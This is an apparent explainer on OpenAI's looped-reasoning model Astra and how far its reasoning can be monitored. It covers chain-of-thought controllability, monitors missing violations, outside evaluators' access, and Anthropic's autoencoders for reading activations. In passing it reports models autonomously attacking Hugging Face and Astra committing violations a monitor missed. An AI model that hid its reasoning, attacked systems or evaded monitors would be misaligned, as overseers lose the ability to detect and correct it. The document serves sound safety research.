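Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about OpenAI making looping respectable. They feared that competitors would follow and go further until nobody could read the reasoning of any frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied largely on OpenAI models' chains of thought to reconstruct a July 2026 incident in which the models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own.

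Some of the critics had been on the same side as Pachocki a year earlier. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that he co-wrote the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report on how well their models can be monitored. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, said the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Korbak and Balesni later worked at OpenAI, which dismissed them and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. The three had argued that OpenAI should stop making changes that reduce monitorability while it relies on monitorability for safety. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

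OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in the system card, the safety report it published with Astra. Understanding AI also cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. Because this ratio compares odds rather than success rates, Astra would solve about 49 percent of a set of tasks if Fable solved 10 percent, and about 90 percent if Fable solved half.

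Not all of the decrease can come from looping. When OpenAI instructed models to modify their written reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases where the chain was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. There is no obvious reason why repeating layers would teach a model to do that. Pachocki says monitoring may get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. To measure how much looping contributes, researchers would need an unlooped model with the same training as Astra, and OpenAI has not released one.

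### OpenAI's study of 10 November

OpenAI's own study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), has 15 authors, including Korbak, and used two indirect measures of monitorability. *No-CoT capability* is what a model can solve without writing a chain of thought, and *CoT controllability* is how far it can change its written reasoning. The models ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia.

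The main finding on pretraining concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is

−(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists OpenAI's values as about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 40 to 47 percent.

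Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without writing out their steps, probably because ordinary text often gives answers without showing the working. For example, to predict the "70" in a sentence about how long Carmen spent on her puzzles, a model has to do the arithmetic in a single pass. Some architectural changes also improve reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

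On this evidence, Pachocki was right that an ordinary transformer with better pretraining would cause some of the same trouble, and the critics were right that architecture can add to it. The effects of pretraining and architecture are hard to separate in Astra because the two changes arrived close together. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards.

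The study's summary mentions "some architectural changes" but not looping, so it does not confirm the report about Astra. It also gives no number of loops and describes no internal states. For both measures, a researcher tells the model to answer at once or to change how it writes, then scores the text without needing to look at a vector. If Astra immediately gives 70 for Carmen's puzzles, the test shows that it can find the total without writing out the steps. These tests cannot show whether 30 and 40 appeared along the way, or in which loop.

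Inc. Russia reports that the study found models with more control over their chains of thought were not better at evading monitors in some separate tests, so control is not in itself evidence of deception. It also reports that the researchers want monitors to examine actions, results and internal processes as well as text.

### What a reading requires

The table sets out what researchers can do with each kind of access to a looped model.

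| What the developer provides | What a researcher can do with it |
|---|---|
| Text interface | Compare answers with and without written reasoning; change a number in the question |
| Recorded states, labelled by layer and loop, plus the output matrix | Apply the logit lens, fit probes and search for intermediate results |
| Weights, or a service that runs and alters the model on request | Swap states between questions; compute the Jacobian lens |
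| Earlier checkpoints and an unlooped twin | Test whether a pattern comes from the loops or from other training |

The labels matter because the rules for where to apply a lens and which loops to edit differed between Ouro and Huginn. Someone with only unlabelled vectors from Astra could easily miss a concept and would have no way to work out Astra's rules.

OpenAI could share recorded states without sharing the weights. The figures for LoopCoder suggest that storage would not be an obstacle. But even a small sample would reveal the width of Astra's vectors and, if properly labelled, how many times it loops, neither of which OpenAI has disclosed.

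A researcher with only a text interface could give Astra the riddle about the country shaped like a boot and forbid it to reason in writing, but would see only its answer. In Ouro and Huginn, Wang and Reid could also look for Italy in the internal states behind each answer.

### Which outsiders have had access

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, received Astra's full written reasoning, which is more than ordinary users get, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). This gave it access to text but not to vectors. For a time, OpenAI allowed the institute to process that text only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective. In one simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra served as the monitor and missed 19 percent of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation.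 When it could also read the full reasoning, it missed 51 percent. OpenAI does not explain the increase or give the number of records in its system card, so the result is hard to generalise.

Outsiders may soon gain access to internal states. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which Mowshowitz describes in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will place researchers at OpenAI and analyse models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's staff, but it plans to publish some. Apollo Research will get selected models and training checkpoints for four months and will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. METR can sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce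 will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

Of the four, Goodfire comes closest to what a reading of Astra would need. But the announced terms don't commit it to studying loops, and a company can debug a training run without examining what one loop passes to the next. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, and that could well include details of the architecture. Mowshowitz notes that the access falls well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. No outside evaluator appears to have published a reading of a closed latent-reasoning model.

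OpenAI itself monitors its models' internal activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's monitoring system, followed by models that review reasoning and tool use. Such probes could flag Astra's internal states even if no one had worked out the steps those states contain.

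### Reading Claude Opus 4.6 through text

A developer with full access can read a great deal from a very large model if the model is ordinary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the company's frontier models, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their method turns a vector into a paragraph of English.

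A natural language autoencoder has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt in which the vector h sits where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a description z. The *reconstructor*, a copy that keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z and tries to produce h again. Training reduces the average squared error

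L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't restore it and the error grows.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an internal vector in an embedding slot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They cut off texts at random points, record the model's vector at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to that point. The verbaliser learns to write the summary from the vector, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vector from the summary. The pair then scores about 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

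The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes descriptions and earns a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original vector, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting into a private code. The finished pairs reach between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic says the descriptions also become more informative during training, although the reward depends only on reconstruction.

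In one causal test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then shifted the model's state by the difference between the results. With a strong enough shift, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time and some lines were odd.

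The method also helped researchers trace a bug in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed the model repeatedly representing the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

Size did not prevent any of this. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic has also released autoencoders for the open models Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Both are far larger than any model with trained continuous thoughts. The method's main weakness, according to the same article, is that its descriptions get the general topic right about 64 percent of the time but specific quotes or numbers only 24 percent. The topic may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a model suspects a test, but Carmen's puzzles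 depend on a specific number, the 30.

### Why this may not work on continuous thoughts

The supervised stage depends on text. An ordinary vector comes from one point in a passage, so a summary of the passage up to that point is a reasonable first guess at what the vector holds. Between Carmen's question and the answer, a Coconut model produces six vectors but no text, so the summary would be the same for all six. Researchers could use the written steps of known solutions instead, but then the verbaliser would learn to give the expected step whether or not the vector held it.

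Good reconstruction would also be harder to interpret. If the description only restated the question, the reconstructor, like SIM-CoT's decoder, might work out the 30 and produce a vector close to the right one. The reconstruction could also lose the 30 despite a good score. An autoencoder at 0.8 misses a fifth of the variation between vectors, and the difference between a thought that holds 30 and one that holds 60 could easily be in that fifth. As with the other readings, patching would be needed to test whether the description is right.

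Looped models pose a different problem, because each autoencoder covers a single layer and a looped layer runs several times. Huginn's lenses were nearly identical from loop to loop, so one autoencoder might work for all of its loops. Ouro's states change form at every loop boundary, so it would probably need several. Astra writes a token after its loops, so OpenAI could pair its states with summaries as Anthropic did. In that respect, Astra should be easier to read than Coconut for anyone with the weights.

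The SIM-CoT version of Llama 3.1 8B is a better candidate for the method than a small model such as GPT-2. The verbaliser is a copy of the model it describes, and an eight-billion-parameter model can write a coherent description, which GPT-2 would struggle to do. The Llama model's weights are also public, and its training problems come with gold traces. Nobody seems to have trained an autoencoder on its thoughts yet.
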